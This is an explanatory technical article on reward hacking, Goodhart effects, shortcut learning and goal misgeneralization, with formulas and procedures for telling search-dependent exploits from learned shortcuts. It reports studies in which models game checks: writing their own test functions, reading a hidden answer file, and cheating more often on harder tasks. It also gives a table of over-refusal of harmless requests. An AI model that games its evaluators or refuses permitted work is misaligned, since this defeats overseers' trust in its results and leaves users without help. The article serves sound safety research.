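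Dependence can even make light tails harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers an evaluator whose scores for correct and for wrong answers both follow normal distributions. Suppose that correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Best-of-n then helps at first and later hurts, because the top scores eventually belong to wrong answers. The crossover comes at roughly

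n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the crossover is at about 90 draws. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is at about 66 million. Engineers who measured the spread of scores a little inaccurately could therefore be wrong about the safe budget by many orders of magnitude.

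El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate recommendation algorithms for users whose stated preferences drift toward whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate scores 56,539 on the true goal, but the candidate with the highest proxy score gets only 986. The simulation is simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat it as strong evidence about real recommenders.

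### Boundaries in reinforcement learning

The tail results treat options as independent draws, but reinforcement learning changes a policy step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically how training on a proxy reward can first help and then hurt. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction.

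If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90 degrees, the policy improves on both as it first moves through the interior. When it reaches a face, it can't go any farther in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the goal. The direction changes again at each further face.

For example, a coding agent might face one decision with three possible actions and at first choose each a third of the time.

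| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug | 4 | 1 |
| Write special cases for the tests | 5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The average proxy reward is 3, so the steepest route takes probability from doing nothing and gives one third of it to repairing the bug and two thirds to the exploit, writing special cases. By the time the probability of doing nothing reaches zero, the agent repairs the bug 44% of the time and writes special cases 56% of the time, and true reward has risen from 0.33 to 0.44. After that, the proxy can rise only if special cases replace repairs, so true reward falls to 0 as the proxy rises from 4.56 to its maximum of 5.

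The exploit had its one-point advantage from the start, but it did no net harm while the agent had something worse to give up. This example doesn't require an unusual distribution of errors. Strong optimization can matter even when the harmful stage involves an action that was common all along, because it exhausts the harmless improvements.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems, with proxies at various angles to the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This was less likely when the angle was smaller.

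They also derive a rule for stopping in time. Developers set an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, track how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of distance moved, and stop when this falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. In the coding example, the angle is about 71 degrees, whose sine is 0.95. The gain per unit of distance drops to 19% of its initial value at the face, so the rule stops training there, with true reward at its peak. Developers would continue only if they were confident that the angle was below about 11 degrees.

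The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward consistent with the bound could fall. It also fails if the bound is wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization starts to hurt. The stopping rule does not really contradict them, since using it requires knowing how far the proxy is from the goal, which developers often don't know either.

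### Agents that do not maximize an evaluation

Some alignment researchers object that a capable agent need not contain a process that favors high scores, like those described above. An agent that aims to find the plan with the best evaluation has a reason to seek out plans that fool the evaluation, but an agent that simply cares about working code does not. The second agent may consider three ways to fix a bug, pick the one that seems best and occasionally make a mistake, but it won't search through millions of plans until it finds one that it wrongly judges to be brilliant. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it will try to avoid such plans, because falling for one would leave it with broken code. On this view, the extreme form of Goodhart's curse is specific to agents designed to seek the plan with the best evaluation.

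*Edge instantiation* replies that an agent can be unambitious overall and still produce an extreme result if any stage of its thinking maximizes something. For example, the part of a satisficing agent that suggests plans might try to minimize its own use of disk space, and so happen to prefer flooding the workshop to carrying four buckets. The later stages would accept either plan, so that part's preference would determine which one the agent carries out.

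The reply shows that modest aims are not enough, but not that every maximizing stage leads to an exploit. A stage that minimizes disk space will find plans that use extremely little of it, but those plans won't necessarily fool the evaluator. The amount of search matters too. Choosing among three plans applies less than two bits of selection, far too little to reach the power-law region in the table above unless the process that proposed the plans had already done much of the searching.

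For systems in use, the objection also leaves out the search that developers do themselves. They can apply best-of-1,000 to a model that isn't optimizing for its score, as in the sorting example. Reinforcement learning is also a search over policies, whatever the resulting policy optimizes for. The objection is strongest against the inference that, because an evaluator is flawed, an agent will search for the flaws while it works.

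An agent that cares directly about the task also has to learn to care about it. If training rewarded it for code that looked finished, it might come to value the appearance of finished code. It would then pursue the wrong goal from its first plan, without a large search. The design would avoid an extreme solution but still fail through a learned shortcut.

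## How to test for a shortcut by changing the learner or the data

When several rules earn the same score in training, a learner can acquire a shortcut through its inductive bias, without a large search. Developers can test for this by breaking the correlation in the data that they suspect caused the failure, while keeping the search pressure the same. If the correlation was the cause, the failure should disappear. They can then train other kinds of learners on the original data to see how much the failure depends on the bias of one kind.

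### Several rules that fit the same data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current name and brought together failures that researchers had studied under older labels such as "dataset bias". In its simplest demonstration, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which cover fewer pixels, are always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify every training picture correctly by shape, size or location. A standard fully connected network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

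In one taxonomy, a shortcut works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails on data that differs systematically. An overfitted rule fails even on fresh data from the same source. The usual test on a random held-out part of the data therefore catches overfitting but not shortcuts.

People decide that shape is the intended feature, since nothing in the pictures marks it as such. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and that defining one requires comparing features with each other. To test for a shortcut, engineers have to name both the feature they intended and the one they suspect.

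All three rules get a perfect score, so selecting by score can't explain why the network learned location. A search that drew rules at random and kept the best would end up with shape and location rules in the same proportion as it drew them. But drawing more programs favored the always-true sorting program, because it outscored every program without an exploit.

### Simple features and available features

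The best-known inductive bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules first and sometimes to learn nothing else. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. They also made images by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph, pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other.

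Four image-recognition architectures learned this task, and all four relied only on the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images had essentially no effect on the outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on cars and trucks alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

Simplicity bias can lower accuracy. In another dataset, a simple feature could predict the right label at most 95% of the time, while any one of several complex features could predict it every time. Small networks trained on this data used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. When the simple feature was removed, the same kinds of network reached 100%. A search that compared rules by their accuracy on new examples would have rejected this shortcut, so stronger selection can work against a learned bias.

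Simplicity is hard to define outside such constructed data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead separate two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label in training, and availability, which is how easily a learner can extract it from the input. They generated data with an intended feature that had a predictivity of 90% and a shortcut that was no more predictive but had a stronger signal in the input. When that signal was strong enough, networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when it was less predictive than the intended feature. They used this baseline because even an optimal classifier gives some weight to a second informative feature.

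Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear component. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the strength of the feature's signal, and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, from the feature's average value in one class to the boundary between the classes. The feature's predictivity is Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

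Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature dominates if its signal is more than 1.24 times as strong. A feature with a predictivity of 60% would need a signal about five times as strong to dominate the 90% feature. The rule predicts which feature dominates but not by how much, and it rests on several simplifying assumptions. In the same analysis, a linear network has no preference for available features.

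In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label, and it relied too much on the larger object even when that object was less predictive. In a bird dataset, networks got better at recognizing birds against misleading backgrounds when the researchers shrank the background or removed its color. Developers who can't remove a correlation from the data may therefore still be able to make the shortcut harder to extract.

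A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the true label are not fully separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rose as this correlation increased.

### Agents that run past the coin

Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of failure in agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. After 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent had learned to complete them reliably.

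When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent could still avoid obstacles in the new levels, so its skills had carried over, but it pursued the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin, but in training an agent could earn it just as well by always going right.

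The agent did not need a rare discovery to fail this way, because running right earned the full reward on every training level. This is true even though it was trained heavily, for 200 million steps.

Counting collected coins would understate the problem, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small gap may reflect only the standard agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate by making the coin invisible and counting how often the agent passed through it.

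A little new data was enough to change the agent's goal. Goal misgeneralization became much less frequent when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins throughout the level.

The shortcut was harder to remove in a second game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A failure that persists after a small change in the data may therefore still be a shortcut.

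The available feature can also be a step toward the goal. One game rewarded agents for opening chests, which required keys. The agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with more keys than chests, they went out of their way to gather keys they could not use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests.

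### A reward that was correct on every example

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) reproduced the CoinRun design in language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training data, while the same answers appeared in random positions in the other. They trained models on each version by reinforcement learning, with the same reward for a correct choice, and tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

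After training on shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A on 33% of the test questions and got 67% right. After training on data where the correct answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, which is about chance. Llama 3.1-8B, trained on the same data, chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. The shortcut was easy to find because even a random guesser picks A a quarter of the time, which corresponds to two bits of selection per question.

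The biased models sometimes reasoned to the correct answer and then chose a wrong one, so lost mathematical ability does not explain all their errors. In one example, a model correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A language-model judge found this mismatch on 66% of questions for the biased Qwen2.5-3B, and on 6% after training on shuffled answers. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19% and 0%.

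The habit of choosing A also spread to unrelated questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, up from 27%. On a question about how to earn a living, it chose killing people over honest work in 84% of samples when killing was option A, and never when killing was option B. Swapping the options shows that the model had learned to prefer a position rather than violence, although Mishra and colleagues tested the swap on only this one prompt.

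### Running the test

The position study already included the main part of a test for shortcuts, because its two training runs differed only in where the correct answers appeared. The full test has four steps.

1. Name the intended feature and the suspected shortcut, and build test inputs on which they disagree. Measure how often the trained system follows the shortcut, and compare this with how often the same behavior would occur by accident.
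2. Write down everything that sets the search pressure: the starting model, the evaluator, the number of training steps, the number of outputs sampled per problem, and any best-of-n selection afterward. Keep all of it fixed.
3. Retrain from the same starting model on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts success. Keep the number of examples the same, and repeat the original training as a control.
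4. Train on the original data again with other random seeds, model sizes and architectures, and measure each result on the inputs from step 1.

Identifying the shortcut to test can be the hardest part. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds training examples whose responses resemble a faulty response, then counts which features recur in their prompts. The tool was applied to Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The model sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

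The researchers also carried out the third step on another of Tülu 3's failures, its denial that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples taught the model to reject false premises by asking when somebody invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject questions in that form even if the premise was true. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions about real inventions with correct answers, the models made fewer false denials and still rejected over 90% of the false premises. Varying the number of examples also strengthens the evidence, since a failure that becomes more common as the correlation gets stronger, and less common as it gets weaker, probably depends on it.

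Step 3 starts training over because further training on corrected data may not fully remove the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled answers. Qwen2.5-3B almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. An engineer who only continued the training could wrongly conclude that the original data did not cause the shortcut.

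The new data must also leave the evaluator's flaws in place. Suppose the developers in the sorting example also dropped the very long lists, which had a tight time limit, when they shuffled the data. Honest programs would get perfect scores too, the always-true program would lose its advantage, and best-of-n would select it only about 0.5% of the time. The failure would disappear when the data changed, even though it was never a shortcut.

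Finally, new data can slow training, so developers should check that the retrained system learned the task at all. Otherwise, the shortcut may have disappeared only because the system learned nothing. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers to compute whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With 18-bit inputs and a fixed number of training steps, accuracy on new inputs was 76% with 8,000 training examples but only 50% with 80,000. The model with more data did not fit even its training examples in that many steps.

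### Reading the results

The combination of results matters more than either retraining experiment alone.

| Correlation broken | Other learners, original data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure disappears | Returns in nearly all of them | A shortcut that most of the tested learners acquire |
| Failure disappears | Returns only in some architectures or sizes | A shortcut that depends on the learner's particular bias |
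| Failure disappears | Returns only in some seeds | Either the bias is weak, or some runs found an exploit by chance |
| Failure remains | Returns in nearly all of them | Another correlated feature, a habit from earlier training, or a common exploit |
| Failure remains | Returns only in some of them | An exploit or old habit that is common in some learners and rare in others |

The evidence for a shortcut is clearest when removing the correlation from the data eliminates the failure, and nearly all other learners trained with the correlation also fail. Developers should then change the data, because a different model would probably learn the same shortcut. If only one architecture fails, they can change either the data or the architecture.

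A failure that doesn't return is harder to interpret. Replacing the learner also replaces the reference policy and its propensity for every exploit. An exploit could vanish in another model just because that model rarely produces it, as the gap between Thaman's two DeepSeek models suggests. Different results across seeds are similarly ambiguous because Deng and colleagues saw reward hacking begin at different times in runs with identical settings. In these cases, developers also need to vary the search pressure.

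If the failure remains after the correlation is gone, the engineer may have suspected the wrong feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool, trained on past decisions, that favored men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. The failure may also come from an earlier stage of training. Tülu 3 learned from supervised examples to answer some mathematics problems with calls to software it could not use, and it still did so after later reinforcement learning on mathematics.

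A few seeds support only rough conclusions. If a failure returns in all three of three runs, its true rate across seeds could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. If it returns in none of the three, the rate could be as high as 63%. If ten runs all have the same outcome, these limits tighten to 74% and 26%. Mishra and colleagues used three seeds per model, which is enough to establish a near-total collapse but not to compare two models with similar rates.

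### Would any learner take the shortcut?

Usually, some learners would not acquire a given shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not learn the location rule in the star and moon pictures, because it is designed to look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. Hermann and colleagues found little bias toward available features in the linear models they tested. Adding a single nonlinear hidden layer created the bias, and adding more layers strengthened it.

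Different architectures can also favor opposite rules when trained on the same data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, gave several kinds of sequence-processing networks training data that fitted more than one rule. LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, and transformers tended toward a rule based on hierarchical structure, while convolutional networks tended toward one based on linear order. Which of these networks would count as taking a shortcut depends on which rule the designers intended.

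Even two parts of one system can learn different shortcuts. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. They shared most of their network and trained on the same levels. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. Apparently the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

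Other differences are a matter of degree. Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) on features of known predictivity and availability. Transformers handled noisy features better but complex ones worse. When the data had only two features, both kinds of network behaved similarly, and with at least 80,000 examples both learned to use the better feature. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain every difference.

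In a harder test, Paren combined five easy features, each correct 60% of the time, with one that was always correct but varied in complexity. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. But both failed to use the perfect feature properly once it involved ten or more bits, unless the easy features were extremely simple. With unlimited fresh examples, the perceptrons improved, but the transformers often did worse. Two learners can therefore learn the same shortcut from one dataset but respond differently to more data.

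The claim that any learner would acquire a shortcut is more plausible when the shortcut carries information that the intended feature lacks. Suppose that visible signs in a chest scan indicate the right diagnosis 80% of the time, that the hospital where the scan was taken indicates it 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If half the patients are ill, even an ideal classifier will follow the hospital whenever the two disagree. Any learner that minimizes errors on this data therefore has a reason to use the hospital, whatever its architecture. When the shortcut adds no information, as with the location of the stars and moons, the learner's inductive bias determines which feature it uses.

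A weaker claim still holds for a stated class of learners. Deep nonlinear networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, tend to rely on the more available of two features when both predict success about equally well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found this in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and proved it for a simple network on one artificial dataset. Much of the evidence comes from small networks and constructed data. An engineer can make a narrower claim about one failure, such as "every transformer we trained on this data learned to choose A, in three sizes and ten seeds". Developers can easily check such a claim and use it to see which changes they have already ruled out.

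### Whether larger models rely on shortcuts less

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that larger models reliably do better. In the position study, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and mostly avoided the shortcut, while smaller ones trained on the same biased data collapsed. Llama 3.1-8B also collapsed, even though it is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine susceptibility.

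A larger model can also perform better on average and still rely on the shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) compared reward models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that judged answers about images. The larger models were more accurate overall, but all three did poorly on some unfamiliar data, where shortcuts based on the text or the image alone no longer worked.

Murray and colleagues searched for misplaced habits in commercial models from late 2025, using an automated process that refined its prompts over several rounds. The table shows the share of the final 75 prompts that triggered each failure in Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models, from the smallest tier to the largest.

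| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Writing unnecessary code | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Analyzing a problem while ignoring distress | 12% | 91% | 39% |

Opus did far better on refusals and contradictions, but worst on unnecessary code. The prompts were chosen to cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often users would see such failures. The models may also differ in their training data, which makes the table weak evidence about the effect of size. To isolate that effect, developers would have to train several sizes on the same data and compare their failure rates on the same inputs, as in step 4 of the test.

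## How to test for search dependence by changing the search pressure

To find out whether a failure depends on search, engineers keep the task and the evaluator fixed, raise the search pressure in steps, and record the proxy score and the true score separately at each step. The failure depends on search if it appears only past some threshold, but needs no search beyond the reference policy if it already appears at the lowest step. The test for a shortcut instead keeps the search pressure fixed and retrains on new data.

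### Raising the pressure in steps

With best-of-n, the lowest step is a single draw with no selection, and each further step can double n. Developers don't need fresh outputs for every step. They can draw one large pool of N outputs, score each of them with the evaluator and with an independent check, and sort them by proxy score from lowest to highest. If they then took a random batch of n outputs from the pool, the output in position i would win with probability

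C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives the expected true score for any n up to N. The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches N, because it then rests on a handful of top outputs, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest n of interest.

The independent check can be a hidden test suite, human review, or an evaluator too slow or expensive for routine use. It must not share the ordinary evaluator's flaws, or both scores will rise and the failure will go unnoticed.

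| Failures at one draw | As n grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Common | They stay about as common | A habit that the evaluator can't tell from good work |
| Common | They become rarer | A habit that the evaluator penalizes, so more search helps |
| Common | They become more common | An exploit that needs little search |
| Rare | They become common | An exploit that depends on search |
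| Rare | They stay rare | No exploit that selection favors within this budget |

Selection makes an exploit more common only gradually. Suppose an exploit outscores everything else and n draws miss it with probability q. Then 2n draws miss it with probability q². Since q − q² is never more than 0.25, doubling n can raise the exploit's share of the selected outputs by at most 25 percentage points. Going from 5% to 95% takes about six doublings. The 25-point limit also holds for any other kind of output, so if a failure goes from almost never happening to almost always happening after one doubling of n, something other than selection has probably changed.

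Developers should also choose the steps before they start. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety failures in language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for evaluators to report results at attempt budgets set in advance. Otherwise, someone could keep sampling until a failure appears, which will eventually happen with almost any system.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead to supply the true, or "gold", scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimized language models against these proxies.

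They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With R as the gain in gold score, the formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at 54 draws, some gain would last until roughly 450,000 draws. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

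Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The value of β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, so the peak came at stronger selection when the evaluator was better.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A threshold found at 5 nats with best-of-n may therefore fall elsewhere with reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, which suggests that the proxy score could serve as a rough common scale.

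A gold score that rises and then falls shows that selection eventually does harm, but not why. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the fall, since optimized outputs drift away from those the reward model was trained on. That is plausible, but Ulurmak and Kurban warn that assigning a failure to one of the four Goodhart categories requires evidence of the mechanism, not just symptoms. In the geometric account of reinforcement learning by Karwowski and colleagues, for example, the same rise and fall occurs without any unusual outputs.

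The peak also depends on how much data went into the evaluator. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If the rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain from optimization is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

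where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data carries no information about the rest. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't add to the guaranteed limit, and it may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

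Even with p = 1, this point rises only from 7.6 nats with 1,000 comparisons to 14.5 nats with a million. Developers would have to roughly square the number of comparisons to double the useful amount of optimization. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. Retraining the reward model partway through a search-pressure test therefore moves the threshold the test is supposed to locate.

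### Selection from a fixed model

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a pool like the one described above. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters had produced 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and an established reward model trained on human preferences had given every response a true score. As proxies, they trained much smaller reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Some training sets were clean, and others had 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among human raters. They repeated each training run with four random seeds, then used the proxies to select among the responses to 800 prompts.

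The hacking threshold is the point past which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. Some of the proxies tested had such a threshold: the true reward peaked and then collapsed as n, the number of draws, grew. If a proxy is at odds with the true reward from the start, the best policy is to take a single draw, with no selection. The language model was the same throughout, so differences in how the true reward changed with n come from the proxies.

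The threshold can come surprisingly early. Suppose that the evaluator ranks honest outputs correctly, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.99, but that worthless exploits fill the top 1% of its ranking. The average true value of the selected output is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

The average true score starts at 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.81 for nine or ten draws, and falls to 0.36 for 100. At the peak, only about one selected output in ten is an exploit. If exploits made up one output in 10,000, the peak would come at about 100 draws, where only 1% of the selected outputs are exploits. In this example the peak lies near 1/√p, where p is the exploit's propensity, while an even chance of selecting the exploit takes about 0.7/p draws. More selection stops helping long before exploits are common, because the gain from choosing among honest outputs is tiny by then. Developers should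 therefore record both the average true score and the share of exploits, since either measure alone can miss something the other shows.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding the threshold from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true reward scores. Because average true reward has at most one peak or trough for best-of-n, the method only has to find the n where the slope of that average is zero. It uses the true scores only once, for calibration. They constructed a test in which the proxy agreed perfectly with the true reward except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where they reversed the relationship. With about 50 or more draws, a softer rule that usually but not always picks high-scoring responses gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n.

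### Training as the source of pressure

Developers often care about reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n, and they can raise the pressure there too, by training longer or sampling more outputs per problem. The results are harder to interpret because each update changes the model that produces the next outputs. An exploit that earns a reward gets sampled more often and then earns more rewards, so it can dominate the outputs in far fewer steps than selection from a fixed model would suggest.

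The 325 training runs of Deng and colleagues show how much the outcome varies. They trained two small Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) on coding problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but did not show the function. A model could write its own version, and the evaluator gave full reward if the solution passed either the real tests or the model's own. In the remaining runs, the model could get full reward by memorizing the examples printed in the problem.

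The initial hacking rate did not determine when hacking took over, and sampling more outputs per problem could make it start earlier. Deng and colleagues offer the natural explanation that with more samples, the model is more likely to find a rare hack, which training then reinforces. This fits search dependence, but they measured onset in training steps, and a run with 64 outputs per problem uses four times as many samples per step as one with 16. Hacking could therefore start at an earlier step without starting after fewer samples. Developers could check this by plotting the hacking rate against the total number of outputs sampled.

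Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than with many of the other problem orders they tried. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are rare and hacks have little competition. They used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to pick four orders that they expected to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

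Such tests need repeated runs at each level of search pressure. For eight training setups with ten runs each, Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by an average of 23.5%. (Their simulator, which used no runs from those setups, was off by 11.3%.) Comparing one run at low pressure with one at high pressure would therefore show little unless the difference was very large.

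### Changing the task or the exploit instead

Researchers can also keep the system the same and make the exploit harder to find, instead of raising the search pressure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text games in which a program can record every use of a planted exploit. The agents could look through a simulated file system while they played. In the word-guessing game Wordle, one file contained the secret word, and the researchers hid that file at six levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, an agent had to list the contents of its home directory and notice the file among decoys. At the highest, the file was encrypted, and the key was elsewhere in a crowded set of directories.

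Five models played 30 trials at each level, and they hacked less often as the file became harder to find. Two of them, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every trial at the lowest level and in none at the other levels. The 0% at the second level is therefore poor evidence that these models would refuse to use an answer file if they found one. They may also have taken the prompt's mention of the file as permission to read it. With no hacks in 30 trials, the true rate at any one level could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

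An agent also searches while it works, so a longer session adds search pressure. Roth and colleagues had three models play sequences of ten Wordle games with a memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before their first hack, and after that they almost always hacked again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed many of these cases.

Models generally hacked more when tasks were harder, the opposite of what happened when exploits were better hidden. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps, such as by cutting the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, and left the exploits as they were. Hacking rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles. Thaman found the same pattern in longer computer tasks, where none of the 13 models cheated less on the hard versions. The cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and that of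 Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8%. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, while the available exploits stayed the same.

The task has to stay fixed during a search-pressure test. Harder problems make honest success rarer, so exploits make up a larger share of successful attempts even if the system produces them no more often than before. Developers who move to harder problems while increasing n can't tell which change caused the failures.

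### The capability confound

Many experiments raise search pressure by using a stronger model, which changes much more than the search. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, and in some settings also the length of training, the precision of actions or the quality of observations. True reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the agents' behavior changed abruptly.

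In one of the traffic cases, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The developers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other drivers slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Highway traffic then moved faster, which raised the proxy, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

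Pan and colleagues treat all four changes as increases in optimization power, which they define as the effective range of policies that an agent can search. But a larger network can also represent policies that a smaller one can't, and it may have a different inductive bias. A small network seems able to represent a policy that stops a car, so size probably affected which policy training found. The experiment cannot show whether a wider search or a different bias caused this. A cleaner test would train many small networks from different random starts and keep the one with the highest average speed. If that one also stopped the car, search alone would be enough to produce the exploit.

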